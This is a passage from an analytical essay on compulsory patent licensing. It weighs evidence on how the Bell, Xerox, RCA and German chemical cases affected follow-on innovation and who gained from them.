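Watzinger and colleagues report no measurable effect for the exempt companies or for those that already had a licence, and they take this as evidence against a boom. It is weak evidence, because these companies made so few citations that a 17 percent rise would have been hard to detect. The best estimates for the two groups, 20 and 16 percent, are also about the same as for the companies that had no licence.

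The foreign companies are better evidence. Their citations did not rise, and the margin of error is narrow enough to make a 17 percent rise unlikely. A worldwide boom in Bell's technologies should have affected these companies too, although a purely American boom might not have. The result also weakens the case that the licences caused the rise, because foreign companies could use the patents free of charge too, although they did not get Bell's technical information.

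The hardest objection to dismiss is that inventors merely switched their citations from other patents to Bell's free ones. The authors looked for lost citations among the patents closest to Bell's, those that matched in both technical class and intended use. These patents lost 0.5 citations per hundred patents a year compared with patents that matched in technical class alone. The margin of error was about 1.0, so the authors conclude that switching either was limited or affected both groups equally.

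The test could easily have missed substitution, because there were 42,607 neighbours and only 4,533 Bell patents. Bell's patents gained about 91 citations a year in total. A loss of just 0.2 citations a year per hundred neighbours would have cancelled that gain, and the test could not have detected so small a loss. The estimated loss of 0.5 per hundred would amount to about 213 citations a year, more than twice what Bell's patents gained, but the estimate is too imprecise to take literally.

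Counting all new patents partly avoids this problem and doesn't depend on who cited whom. The authors compared 1,209 narrow technology groups containing a freed Bell patent with about 5,000 that had none. From 1955 to 1960, patent applications in the Bell groups were 25 percent higher than they would have been if both sets of groups had grown by the same number of patents. The gap kept widening after 1960, and the authors conclude that the decree permanently increased American innovation.

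That conclusion is much less secure than the finding about citations. The Bell groups started out far larger, with about 9.7 applications a year against 2.2. The other groups grew by 0.5 applications, or 24 percent. If the Bell groups had grown by the same percentage, they would have reached 12.0 applications. They reached 12.7, so by this comparison the effect is about 6 percent instead of 25. The gap also began to widen in 1953, before Bell had proposed the licensing terms.

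Free access very probably led other inventors to build on Bell's patents more than they would have otherwise, by roughly 10 to 17 percent. It is much less certain whether it led them to invent more in total.

### Why patents struck down in court show a larger effect

Galasso and Schankerman, in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, found an effect about three times as large. Invalidating a patent, which lets anyone use the invention, raised later citations by 50 percent on average, though the effect varied a good deal with the bargaining conditions between the owner and possible users. The economists studied rulings on patent validity by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to invalidate patents. This let the economists separate the effect of invalidation from the qualities that made a patent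 weak.

A patent reaches that court only if somebody wants the invention enough to pay for a long legal fight and the two sides have failed to agree on a licence. Most of Bell's patents did not meet these conditions. A government investigation in 1934 found that Bell was using fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled, and many of the companies that wanted a Bell licence had already bought one. Both results could even be true of the same portfolio. For example, a third of the citations that Bell's patents would normally have drawn might have been to patents that were blocking somebody. If freeing those patents raised their citations by 50 percent and freeing the rest had no effect, the average rise would be 17 percent.

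By the time of these court cases, patents could also block more than they had in the 1950s, because Congress's reforms around the creation of the Federal Circuit in 1982 had made them broader and stronger. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that compulsory licensing might therefore have a larger effect today.

Newer European evidence is closer to the Bell figure. In *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues (2025) studied patents that were challenged at the European Patent Office after being granted. They found that invalidation raised citations by 16 percent on average, with larger effects for the least and the most valuable inventions than for those in between. These patents had challengers too, so having a challenger can't by itself explain the 50 percent figure. The American court cases probably involved unusually bitter disputes over unusually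 important patents, which makes them a poor guide to what happens when a government opens a company's whole portfolio.

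## Is legal permission enough, or must know-how be taught?

In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell licensed the transistor on its own terms and taught the buyers how to make it. During the First World War, the US government had seized thousands of German chemical patents and licensed them to American companies, whose chemists had to work out the processes without the owners' help. Patents building on the transistor jumped within about a year, while the German licences took most of a decade to have their full effect. Teaching may explain the difference in speed, but the two cases also differed in several other ways.

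### What Bell sold for $25,000

In September 1951 Bell held a symposium on the transistor for about 300 people from its own staff, the armed forces and military contractors. According to PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999), attendees left knowing what a transistor could do but little about how to build one. To learn that, a company had to buy a licence for $25,000, or about $245,000 in 2021 dollars.

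The fee was an advance on royalties, so it cost little for a company that went on to sell transistors. Nagler and colleagues report that Bell charged 5 percent of a transistor's net selling price in 1950 and 2 percent from 1953. A licensee could sell $500,000 worth of transistors at the higher rate, or $1.25 million worth at the lower one, before it owed Bell anything more. Bell charged no royalties on hearing aids, the first important product, to honor Alexander Graham Bell's work on them.

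Bell gave the lessons at a nine-day symposium in April 1952, which over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended. EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* quotes Bell's own history, which gives a figure of 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. The attendees spent most of the symposium at Bell Labs in New Jersey and the last two days at the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric had started making transistors only the previous October.

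Jack Kilby attended Bell's transistor lectures for Centralab, a Milwaukee company that made electronic parts, including hearing-aid circuits. *An Interview with Jack S. Kilby* (Norberg, 1984) records his memories of them. Bell's staff read papers every morning and on many afternoons, and showed the visitors around the laboratory. Companies that already knew something about transistors were careful not to share it with Bell or each other. Bell handed out no drawings, and Kilby thought its lecture books were written more like scientific papers than like instructions.

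But Kilby had seen the machines, including the zone refiner, which purified germanium, the material of most early transistors. It was a long quartz tube with about a dozen heating coils. As a bar of germanium moved slowly through the tube, it melted at each coil and froze again. Impurities tended to collect at one end of the bar, which the operator could cut off. Nobody sold such a machine, so Kilby built one from his memory of Bell's, and it worked. Even so, he and one or two colleagues needed a year to eighteen months to set up all the equipment for making transistors.

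Sony, then a small company called Tokyo Tsushin Kogyo, learned in a different way. Computer History Museum's *1952* places it at the April symposium, probably by mistake, since EEJournal's list of 34 companies that attended includes no Japanese ones. According to EEJournal, Sony's co-founder Masaru Ibuka visited the United States that spring but could not get a meeting with Bell or Western Electric. Japan's trade ministry had already told Ibuka that the process was too complex for such a small company, and it refused approval again when Sony later signed a provisional agreement with Western Electric. The ministry approved the agreement only after a change of staff at the end of 1953.

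By then Sony's engineers had studied two textbooks, one of them Bell's. Otani (2017), in *Technology Transfer as a Dialogical Process Crossing the Pacific Ocean*, found that the books taught them the basics but contained little about the manufacturing process or the equipment they needed. In early 1954 Sony therefore sent Kazuo Iwama to the United States. According to Shimura's *Sony who was Particular about Consumer Application*, he spent about 20 days there, mainly at Western Electric's Allentown factory. The company did not let him take notes or make sketches in the factory, so he wrote reports from memory in his hotel room and sent them to Tokyo. His colleagues tried out what he described, and he used their results to decide what to look for next. They made working transistors before he came home, and Sony began to sell them in July 1954.

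Kilby and Iwama both had a book, but each also relied heavily on what he had seen in Bell's buildings. Iwama had the advantage of being able to go back and look again after an experiment failed, which Kilby's nine-day course did not allow.

### The rise in citations after 1952

Nagler and colleagues started with 110 Bell patents, published by 1952, from the researchers who developed the transistor. They dropped 27 that the government had kept secret during the Second World War. They then matched 72 of the remaining 83 to other companies' patents by technology class, publication year and number of citations before 1952.

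From 1953 until they expired, Bell's 72 patents received 2.02 more citations a year per ten patents than the matched patents, which received 1.48. This is an increase of about 135 percent, with a plausible range of about 65 to 210 percent. It amounts to only 14 or 15 additional citations a year for all 72 patents, but the effect is much larger than that of the 1956 decree, which by the same method added 0.18 citations a year per ten patents to Bell's other patents. The economists also found no fall in citations to similar patents outside Bell, so inventors do not seem to have simply switched from citing those to citing Bell's.

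Much of the increase came from other technical fields. Of the 2.02 additional citations, 0.88 came from patents in a different field from the Bell patent they cited, compared with 0.03 out of 0.18 for the other Bell patents, freed in 1956. We should expect this spread across fields from a general-purpose technology.

Citations did not rise further when the royalty on these patents fell to zero in 1956. Kilby likewise recalled that the new terms had not changed much for Centralab. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than the royalty rate. This seems right for low royalties, but the 1956 change removed only the last 2 percentage points, so we can't infer much from it about what would have happened if Bell had charged 20 percent or chosen its licensees one at a time.

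The 72 patents may not represent the transistor well. On average, Bell applied for them in 1941, about six years before its researchers built the first working transistor. The economists included everything the team had patented, such as Russell Ohl's patent on the solar cell. When they picked transistor patents in other ways, for example by the words in the text, they found similar though sometimes smaller effects.

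A greater difficulty is that the transistor may have been about to spread quickly anyway. The most-cited patent in the control group covers television equipment, and no patent in the group had uses as wide as the transistor's. So the economists also compared citations to the same Bell patents from different groups of inventors, which avoids the need for matched patents. Citations from outside telecommunications rose by 2.0 to 2.1 more than citations from inside it, where Bell shut out its competitors. But a boom in radios and computers would have produced the same pattern.

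IBM, RCA and General Electric are a more useful comparison because they already had licensing agreements with Bell. The 1952 offer gave them little new permission, but they would have taken part in any boom. Their citations rose too, but citations from outside telecommunications rose by 1.0 to 1.3 more. If a boom caused the whole rise at these three companies, the opening had only about half the effect that the main estimate suggests. But IBM and General Electric also went to the 1952 symposium, so some of their rise may have come from the lessons there.

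### How much of the rise came from the companies Bell taught?

Bell sold the licence and the lessons together, so Nagler and colleagues used attendance lists from AT&T's archives to try to separate their effects. They split the citations by whether the citing company had sent anyone to the 1951 and 1952 symposia, and by whether it was among the first licensees. The figures are annual citations per ten patents.

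| Citing companies | Matched patents | Extra for Bell's patents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 2.02 | 136% |
| Attended a symposium | 0.11 | 0.66 | 612% |
| Did not attend | 1.37 | 1.36 | 99% |
| First licensees | 0.04 | 0.40 | 925% |
| Neither attended nor first licensees | 1.08 | 1.21 | 112% |

The increase was about six times the matched level for the attendees and about nine times for the first licensees. These multiples are large partly because the starting numbers are tiny. The matched level for the first licensees was about one citation every three years across 72 patents. The increase for this group is also only weakly statistically significant.

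Attendees account for 0.66 of the 2.02 additional citations, or a third. Adding the first licensees who did not attend brings the total to 0.81, or 40 percent. The other 60 percent came from companies in neither group, whose citations roughly doubled. The 112 percent increase given for these companies may be slightly too high. Attendees and first licensees together can account for at most 0.15 of the 1.48 citations to matched patents, which would leave at least 1.33 for everyone else and make the increase about 90 percent. The table's lower figure for everyone else's citations to matched patents could be correct if the economists left out inventors who had no company.

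These percentages probably overstate how much the lessons helped the attendees. As Nagler and colleagues point out, the companies chose to attend or Bell chose them. A company that sends engineers to New Jersey for nine days is probably planning to work on transistors, and would have patented more than others even if Bell had taught it nothing.

For the companies that did neither, the authors conclude that Bell's patents and lecture books were enough without attending a symposium. One reason to doubt that these companies managed without help is that Bell restricted the 1952 edition of the books. Centralab's copy was printed with its parent company's name and marked for that company's use only, and Van Nostrand did not publish a commercial edition until 1958. Copies may have circulated earlier, but a company without a licence could not simply order one.

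Second, the data identify only the first licensees. Sony did not attend or buy one of the first licences, so it is presumably counted as neither an attendee nor a licensee. But Western Electric had licensed Sony by 1954 and let Iwama watch transistors being made. Other late licensees may have had similar help. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Makimoto Library / Exhibit I / Episode 3*, Japanese companies that signed technology contracts routinely sent their best engineers to their American partners, as Hitachi did with RCA.

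Many other companies may have needed neither lessons nor a licence, because they could buy transistors. A company that put a bought transistor into a new kind of control circuit could patent the circuit and cite Bell without knowing how to grow a crystal. This would help explain why 1.20 of the 2.02 additional citations came from companies with no known Bell licence of any kind before 1956, and why so many of the citations came from other fields. If this explanation is right, the licences and lessons helped a few dozen manufacturers directly and many more companies indirectly, through the manufacturers' products.

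Companies could also get know-how by hiring Bell's staff, as Texas Instruments did when it recruited Gordon Teal to put transistors into mass production. But citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators did not rise, so hiring probably explains little of the overall increase in citations.

Nagler and colleagues cannot tell whether the opening led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. They write that somebody would surely have thought of the integrated circuit, for example, but they doubt that Kilby would have invented it as early as 1959. Kilby agreed in *Jack Kilby*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, that "humankind eventually would have solved the matter". He mentioned other efforts at the time and said that Robert Noyce of Fairchild would have shared the prize had he lived. Noyce's work suggests that the integrated circuit would have arrived soon even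 without Kilby. But it is weak evidence of how long the invention would have taken without Bell's openness, because Fairchild's founders had also started from Bell's documents.

### Patents without their owners' help

Germany dominated organic chemistry before the First World War. Its companies received 70 percent of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American companies use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress extended the Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed the chemical patents for the government at below-market rates, and more than one company could license the same patent.

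By 1926, 326 companies had taken licences, but only for 727 of the more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents. Nobody licensed the other five-sixths.

*Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measures how the licences affected American invention. It covers nearly 129,000 US chemical patents granted between 1875 and 1939, in 7,248 narrow patent-office subclasses, 336 of which contained a licensed patent. After 1918, American inventors' annual patents per subclass rose by 0.151 more in those 336 subclasses than in the others. The average subclass had 0.619 a year, so the increase was 24 percent, though the paper's summary figure is 20 percent. The 2009 working paper reported an increase of 0.118 a year, or 17 percent.

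Some of their other estimates are lower. The increase was 16 percent when they left out subclasses that the patent office created after 1919. It was 8 percent, and not statistically significant, when they counted each patent only in its main subclass, although each additional licence still had a significant effect. The effect could therefore be about as large as that of the Bell decree, or smaller.

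The war also cut off German supplies, and Congress raised tariffs on imported chemicals, so American chemists had reasons to invent more even without licences. But these changes affected organic chemistry generally, while the extra patents came in the licensed subclasses. French inventors, who could not get licences under the Act, did not patent more in those subclasses. Patenting by American inventors also increased more there than patenting by other non-German inventors.

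The effect took years to appear. Moser and Voena date patents by when they were granted, typically about three years after the application. The increase became statistically detectable in patents granted in 1927, so it began with applications from around 1924. It reached its full size only in the early 1930s, with applications from about 1928 or 1929, and was above 40 percent after 1932. The working paper dates most of the licences to 1920 and 1921, which puts the full effect on applications eight to nine years later. The published article dates most of them to between 1919 and 1922, which makes the delay six to nine years.

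American patents then lasted seventeen years, so every licensed patent granted before 1914 had expired by 1931. By the time the effect was largest, anyone could use those inventions without a licence, but the early licensees still had up to a decade of practice.

### What the German patents left out

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, used in fertiliser and explosives, from nitrogen and hydrogen, which react at a useful rate only over a suitable catalyst. The German company BASF's patents carefully described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures, but omitted details of which catalysts the company used and how it prepared them. American companies took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

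In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make cinchophen, a treatment for gout, by following the confiscated drug patents, and failed. He should have succeeded, because a patent must enable a skilled practitioner to make the invention. But a single failure in a courtroom dispute is limited evidence, since the side that arranged the test may have picked an especially obscure patent.

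Even patents and machinery together were not enough. The Winthrop Chemical Company bought the American production equipment of the German company Bayer, along with its patents, and was supposed to make 63 drugs. But the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and "nobody knew how to run the machines".

In November 1916, the British company Levinstein agreed to share with Du Pont what it knew about making indigo dye, including what it had learned from a German plant that the British government had confiscated. Du Pont's first batches still came out green, and it struggled with indigo for several years.

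Du Pont seems to have learned things from practice that it did not learn from the patents. In the subclasses where it took a licence, each licence was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year, compared with 0.014 more for a licence held by another company. This is consistent with learning by making the product, which a company can do only with its own licence. But Du Pont chose its licences and may have picked subjects it was already planning to research, so the difference does not prove that it learned this way.

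### How far does teaching explain the difference in speed?

Teaching surely saved time for companies that wanted to make transistors themselves. Kilby could copy a zone refiner because he had seen one, while Freedman had only the text of the patents. Bell also wanted its licensees to succeed, whereas BASF had written its patents to keep competitors from copying the process.

The American chemical companies, however, were much further behind than Bell's licensees. Bell had been manufacturing transistors for only six months when it taught its licensees, so even its engineers had little experience to pass on. By one history that Moser and Voena cite, Du Pont was trying to do in months what had taken the Germans six or seven decades. American companies also took licences in areas where they were weaker. Before the Act, American inventors had produced half of the patents in the subclasses that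 companies chose to license, compared with 85 percent in all the subclasses where a confiscated patent was available. A nine-day course would hardly have closed such a gap, and Du Pont's trouble with indigo suggests that even longer help might not have closed it quickly. But that help was second-hand, and Bayer's own supervisors might have done better.

The recession of 1920, rather than a lack of know-how, probably caused part of the delay. It hit Du Pont's dye research so hard that its chemists washed their own dishes and ran their own errands. The two studies also measure different things. A company could cite a Bell patent as soon as it designed something with a transistor in it, but Moser and Voena counted all new American patents in a subclass, which would rise only once American chemists were inventing more there. The German licences first had a detectable effect two to five years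 after most of them were granted, so comparing the transistor's early jump with the full effect in chemistry exaggerates the difference.

The transistor data also suggest that teaching was not the only cause. Companies that had not attended the symposia doubled their citations, and the increase began at about the same time as it did for attendees. Some of these companies had other help, but probably not all of them did. Teaching probably explains some of the difference of several years between the two cases, but the Americans' weak start in organic chemistry probably explains more.

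Teaching mattered most to companies that wanted to reproduce a technology. Centralab and Sony needed to see how Bell made transistors. American companies needed either help from the Germans or years of practice to reproduce German dyes and drugs.

A fairer test would compare companies that got the same patents on the same day, some with the know-how and some without. The 1956 decree came close to this, because foreign companies got the free patents without Bell's technical information. Their citations of the patents did not rise. Foreign companies may have had less use for American patents, but the result is what we would expect if permission alone did little.

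## Who gains: direct rivals, newcomers or foreign firms?

Foreign companies made little use of the patents that Bell had to make freely available in 1956, and makers of telephone equipment did not use them much more. But after the US government made Xerox license its photocopier patents in 1975, foreign companies that competed directly with Xerox gained the most.

### How Xerox kept its rivals out

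In 1938 Chester Carlson, a physicist and patent attorney, invented xerography, which uses static electricity and dry powder to print an image. More than a dozen large companies turned him down before a small photographic firm in Rochester, New York, later renamed Xerox, agreed to develop the process in 1946. The firm spent more on its 914 copier than it earned in all of the 1950s. The 914 came out in 1959 and made copies on ordinary paper within seconds. By 1968 Xerox's annual sales had grown 25-fold.

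Xerox held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to anyone who wanted to make plain-paper copiers. It agreed to license a simpler process that needed specially coated paper, and this distinction mattered in the Second Circuit's *Scm Corporation, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Xerox Corporation, Defendant-appellee* (1981). IBM brought out a plain-paper copier in 1970 and Litton Industries followed in 1972, and Xerox sued both for infringement. At that point 25 companies sold copiers in the United States, but only these three sold plain-paper ones, and Xerox took 95 percent of the revenue.

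Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, argues that Xerox probably refused because licences would have cost it more in lost sales than they brought in. Suppose Xerox earns $100 million a year alone, but competition with a rival would lower prices so that the two earned $70 million combined. Even if Xerox took the rival's whole profit as a royalty, it would have only $70 million, so the rival cannot offer enough to get a licence. A company in another industry takes no sales from the patent's owner, so both can profit from a deal. If this is right, owners will often license voluntarily to everyone except their direct rivals, who therefore have the most to gain from a compulsory licence.

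The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed an antitrust complaint against Xerox in late 1972. It accused Xerox of keeping competitors out with a large, obscure collection of patents and the threat of lawsuits. It also objected to Xerox's pricing, including its policy of leasing copiers but never selling them. Under the 1975 settlement that Gilbert describes, each licensee could license three patents for free and the rest for a low, capped royalty. The decree also covered Xerox's foreign patents and any patents it received until 1981, and it required Xerox to drop its infringement suits. The FTC gave up all but one of its pricing demands.

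### What happened to the copier market

More than a dozen companies entered the plain-paper copier market in the 1970s, including Kodak and Savin from the United States and Canon, Konica and Ricoh from Japan. Prices fell by more than 30 percent between 1972 and 1977. Xerox's share of net new placements, meaning copiers installed minus copiers removed, fell from nearly 100 percent to under 20 percent.

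A share measured in this way can collapse while most of the copiers in offices are still Xerox's. If offices have 100,000 copiers, all made by Xerox, and add 20,000 in a year, of which 3,000 are Xerox's, Xerox has 15 percent of the new machines but 86 percent of all machines. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), a critical account from a Washington think tank, says Xerox's US market share fell from about 95 percent to less than 14 percent within four years of the decree. The licences can't explain the whole fall, because IBM and Litton had entered the market before 1975.

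To estimate the licences' effect on invention, Mamrak counted US patent applications from everyone except Xerox between 1970 and 1985, in 2,210 narrow technology groups. The decree opened Xerox patents in 313 of these groups. Xerox's patents made up less than 0.5 percent of the patents in force in 150 of the 313, and more than 10 percent in 20. If the licences increased invention, patenting should have grown more in groups where Xerox's share was larger than in related groups where it was smaller.

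Each additional percentage point in Xerox's share went with 0.19 more applications a year after 1975. Across all the groups, that is about 160 more applications a year, an increase of 1.4 percent. The increase came from groups with at least five Xerox patents. Applications without a close chain of citations back to Xerox's patents did not increase.

The 1.4 percent figure isn't directly comparable to the 17 percent rise in citations to Bell's patents, because the two measure different things. Many of the inventions in Mamrak's groups have nothing to do with copiers, which makes any effect on copiers look small. The licensed Xerox patents gained about 2 citations a year per hundred patents compared with similar patents, the same as Bell's. The Xerox gain came mainly in 1977 to 1979 and then faded.

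### Were the winners really Japanese?

The table converts Mamrak's estimates for each country into additional US applications a year, rounded to the nearest five.

| Applicants | Additional applications | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 5 to 315 |
| Japanese | 120 | 15 to 225 |
| American | 25 | −40 to 90 |
| Other foreign | 15 | −5 to 40 |

Japanese applicants account for about three-quarters of the increase, and their patenting in the affected groups rose by about 5.4 percent. Mamrak finds no statistically significant effect on American applicants. The published version in the Journal of Industrial Economics, *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, also attributes the rise to Japanese competitors. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary from the consultancy where Mamrak works, also reports no significant change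 among American firms.

The evidence that Japanese companies gained is stronger than the evidence that American ones did not. The range for American companies runs up to 90 applications a year, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, even the gap between the Japanese and American figures could be due to chance. But other evidence also suggests that Japanese companies gained. They patented more at home in the same technologies, so they were not simply taking out American patents on inventions they already had. Japan's copier exports to the United States grew faster after 1975 than its other exports, and faster than other countries' copier exports.

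A harder problem is that Japanese companies were patenting more every year anyway. Mamrak found that the companies with the most experience in copier technology pulled far ahead of other Japanese companies after 1975, so a national boom cannot explain the whole result. A boom limited to Japan's camera and office machine makers could still explain some of it, because these were often the companies with copier experience.

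### Why start-ups and most American companies gained little

Established companies, which Mamrak defines as those with at least ten US applications from 1970 to 1975, filed 57 percent of all applications in the sample but accounted for nearly all of the increase. After the Bell decree, by contrast, young and small inventors and companies made about 70 percent of the additional citations.

One likely reason is that the two owners had shut out different companies. Bell's licences had been hardest to get for small companies with no patents to trade, while Xerox had refused everyone, including IBM. A start-up making copiers would also have had to set up factories and find dealers and repair staff, whereas many of Bell's patents were useful for much simpler products.

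Mamrak also measured how close each company's earlier patents were to Xerox's. The score is Xerox's average share of patents in the groups where the company had patented. For example, a company with half its patents in a group where Xerox held 10 percent, and half in groups where Xerox held none, would score 5 percent. The increase came mainly from companies with scores in the top tenth. These included Canon, Konica, Minolta, Ricoh, Sharp and Toshiba, which knew a good deal about the technology before they could use Xerox's patents.

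But experience was not enough. Only 26 of the 163 companies in the top tenth were Japanese, and the other 137 showed no clear increase. Differences in company size and other measurable characteristics did not explain the gap between the two groups either.

Their choice of products may explain it better. American entrants such as IBM and Kodak made large, fast copiers, competing with Xerox where it was strongest. This made sense for IBM because it could sell the copiers through its existing sales network for mainframe computers. The Japanese companies made smaller, cheaper desktop machines for offices that needed fewer copies. They kept costs down by using standard parts from outside suppliers and automating their factories.

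The patents give this account some support. Mamrak searched the titles and abstracts of patents from the companies closest to Xerox for words such as "compact", "desktop" and "portable". The share containing such a word rose slightly to about 12 percent among the Japanese companies and fell among the others. The search is crude because it also counts words like "simple" and "size". The Japanese companies' patents also covered about 4 percent more distinct technologies.

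The success of desktop copiers makes Xerox's earlier refusals to license harder to explain. Its patents were holding back a kind of copier that it was not making itself. Xerox barely served customers who made few copies, so it might have collected royalties on small machines without losing many sales. It may have feared that the makers of small copiers would move on to large ones, or it may not have realised how many people wanted a small one.

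ITIF calls the Xerox case "the destruction of a world-leading company" and says that only the United States would celebrate it. Writing for a general audience, Mamrak replies that American customers got cheaper and more innovative copiers, whatever the inventors' nationality. Both can be right about the facts, because the decree worked well for a competition agency that wanted to protect buyers but poorly for a government that wanted to keep copier technology in American hands. Nobody has estimated whether customers gained more than Xerox and its workers lost.

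### What happened when Bell lost its captive customers

The last of the patents freed by the 1956 decree expired in 1973. In 1974 Bell's manufacturer, Western Electric, still had 82 percent of the American market for telephone equipment, so rivals needed more than the right to use old inventions.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, alleging that Bell had refused to connect other companies' equipment to its network, kept competing long-distance carriers from reaching local customers, and steered most of its purchases to Western Electric. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. The new companies could buy equipment from anyone but could not manufacture it, and they had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms.

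Western Electric's share of the Bell operating companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment in the United States rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares American inventors' patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in similar technologies where it had not. Patenting in Bell's technologies rose by 19.0 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 31.1 percent). That is 1,065 additional patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all US patents granted to American inventors.

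Companies outside the Bell System made the gains. The Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24 percent, but produced no fewer top inventions. The net figure of 1,065 already includes this decline. Spending on telecommunications research also rose after the breakup, which suggests that companies were inventing more, not just filing more patents on the same work. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies, with patents appearing in about 8.9 percent more of the narrowest categories.

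Congress strengthened patents in the same years, but this should have affected both sets of technologies. A boom in digital telephone equipment is harder to rule out, because it would have raised patenting mainly where Bell was active. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore also looked at the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to shut out competing refiners and explorers, much as Bell used its local networks. Patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9 percent after the breakup, with a range of 5.3 to 24.6 percent. A similar result in a different industry makes a digital boom a less likely explanation for the Bell result, though the spread of the car was raising demand for oil at the time.

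The breakup is good evidence that Bell's control over customers had held its rivals back. It doesn't show that the earlier licensing was useless, because the companies that entered in the 1980s had both customers and free use of Bell's older inventions. The study also doesn't show whether foreign manufacturers gained more than American ones, since it left out inventors living abroad.

### RCA and the Japanese television makers

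Unlike Xerox, RCA, the leading American inventor in radio and television, licensed its patents to almost everyone and relied largely on the royalties for income. Between 1952 and 1956 it collected about $1 billion in 2023 dollars, more than three-quarters of all royalties in its industry. But a company that wanted a few RCA patents had to pay for a whole package, and the Justice Department sued over this practice in 1954. The 1958 settlement made most of RCA's radio and television patents free to American companies.

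RCA could still charge foreign companies for licenses, and it turned to Japan. From 1960 to 1968 it made licensing agreements with 169 Japanese companies. Some agreements included training, as Western Electric's dealings with Sony had, and RCA stationed a few licensing staff in Tokyo. RCA had no sales in Japan to lose, and it seemed unconcerned that its licensees might one day export to the United States.

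*Sources and Consequences of Market Power* (Mamrak, 2024) found that after 1958 Japanese applicants filed about 111 more US patents a year in RCA's technologies than they otherwise would have, an increase of 16 percent. German applicants, who apparently had no RCA licences, showed no such increase. About two-thirds of the extra patents came from RCA's Japanese licensees. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the estimated increase is about 90 percent when the calculation treats every technology with at least one RCA patent alike.

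Mamrak also followed 42 licensees that had filed at least five US patents between 1950 and 1980. After getting a licence, each filed about 4.3 more patents a year than a comparison group built from other Japanese companies, or 2.9 more than a different one. Most of the rise came two to three years after the agreement. However, these companies had chosen to pay for RCA's technology and were probably planning to expand anyway.

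This is better evidence for paid licences with some teaching than for free ones. American companies got the patents free, yet the number of American television makers fell from about 30 in 1960 to one in 1990. The study did not estimate what these companies invented as a result of the decree, or how they would have done without it. Japanese companies also had a home market that their government closed to foreign sellers. It is also unclear how much the American settlement contributed to the wave of licensing in Japan. RCA could have sold licences there just as profitably before 1958, and had already made agreements with four companies, including Sony.

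A January 1956 decree also required IBM to license its patents. Bell's decree came the same month, so it would be difficult to tell from electronics patents which decree caused a change.

### When an opening helps a direct competitor

Opening patents helps a direct competitor only if patents are the main thing keeping it out. IBM and Litton had plain-paper copiers ready to sell and Xerox went to court to stop them, which strongly suggests that patents were the main barrier there. The FTC dropped most of its demands about pricing, and other companies entered anyway. This supports the economist Timothy Bresnahan's judgement, which Mamrak quotes, that the pricing practices were "the fruits not the causes of monopoly power". Patents were a much smaller obstacle for makers of telephone equipment, who could usually get a licence from Bell even before 1956.

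The competitor also needs customers who are free to buy from it. An office manager could replace a Xerox machine with a Canon, but local telephone companies in the Bell System bought their equipment from Western Electric until the system was broken up.

Finally, the competitor must already be able to do most of what the patents don't cover. Canon and Ricoh could design and mass-produce precision machines before 1975. The American companies that licensed German chemical patents had customers but lacked the skills.

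| Case | Were patents the main barrier? | Could rivals reach customers? | Did rivals have the skills? | Effect on rivals' inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German chemicals, from 1919 | Partly | Yes | Few | Rose after several years |
| Bell's telephone patents, 1956 | No | Hardly | Yes | Little or none |
| Xerox, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Some did | Rose, mostly in Japan |
| Bell breakup, 1984 | No | Yes, after the breakup | Yes | Rose |

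Four cases are too few to prove that all three conditions are necessary, and the conditions are easier to spot in hindsight than in advance. In 1975 an official could have seen that Xerox's patents were blocking competitors and that offices could choose their own copiers. The official would have found it much harder to predict that Japanese camera and electronics makers, rather than IBM or Kodak, would be best placed to use the patents.

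Being foreign does not seem to be an advantage in itself. Foreign companies made no measurable use of Bell's free patents, perhaps partly because the decree freed American patents, which matter only to a company that makes or sells products in the United States. The Xerox decree covered foreign patents too, so Canon could use the same inventions in Japan, Europe and America.

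## Does sharing reduce the originator's own research?

When Japanese companies began selling copiers under the 1975 licences, Xerox worked harder on its own products. *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property* (Scherer and Watal, 2014) quotes the memoirs of David Kearns, later Xerox's chief executive. By Kearns's account, his predecessor admitted in 1977 that competitors were out-engineering Xerox in major parts of its market, and that it could no longer "take its sweet time developing and marketing products". By Finnegan's argument, a company made to share should instead invest less. It makes sense for a company to work harder when it has to share its last invention, but to invest less if it expects to have to share its next one.

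### Sharing the last invention and sharing the next

Finnegan had in mind an investor who starts with nothing. A company that already sells a successful product also has to ask what it would earn if it did no new research. Call that profit *N*. Suppose a new invention costs *c* to develop and would bring total profits of *W* if the company keeps it exclusive, or *S* if it has to share it, and the chance of having to share is *p*. The research is worth doing if

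(1 − *p*)*W* + *pS* − *N* > *c*.

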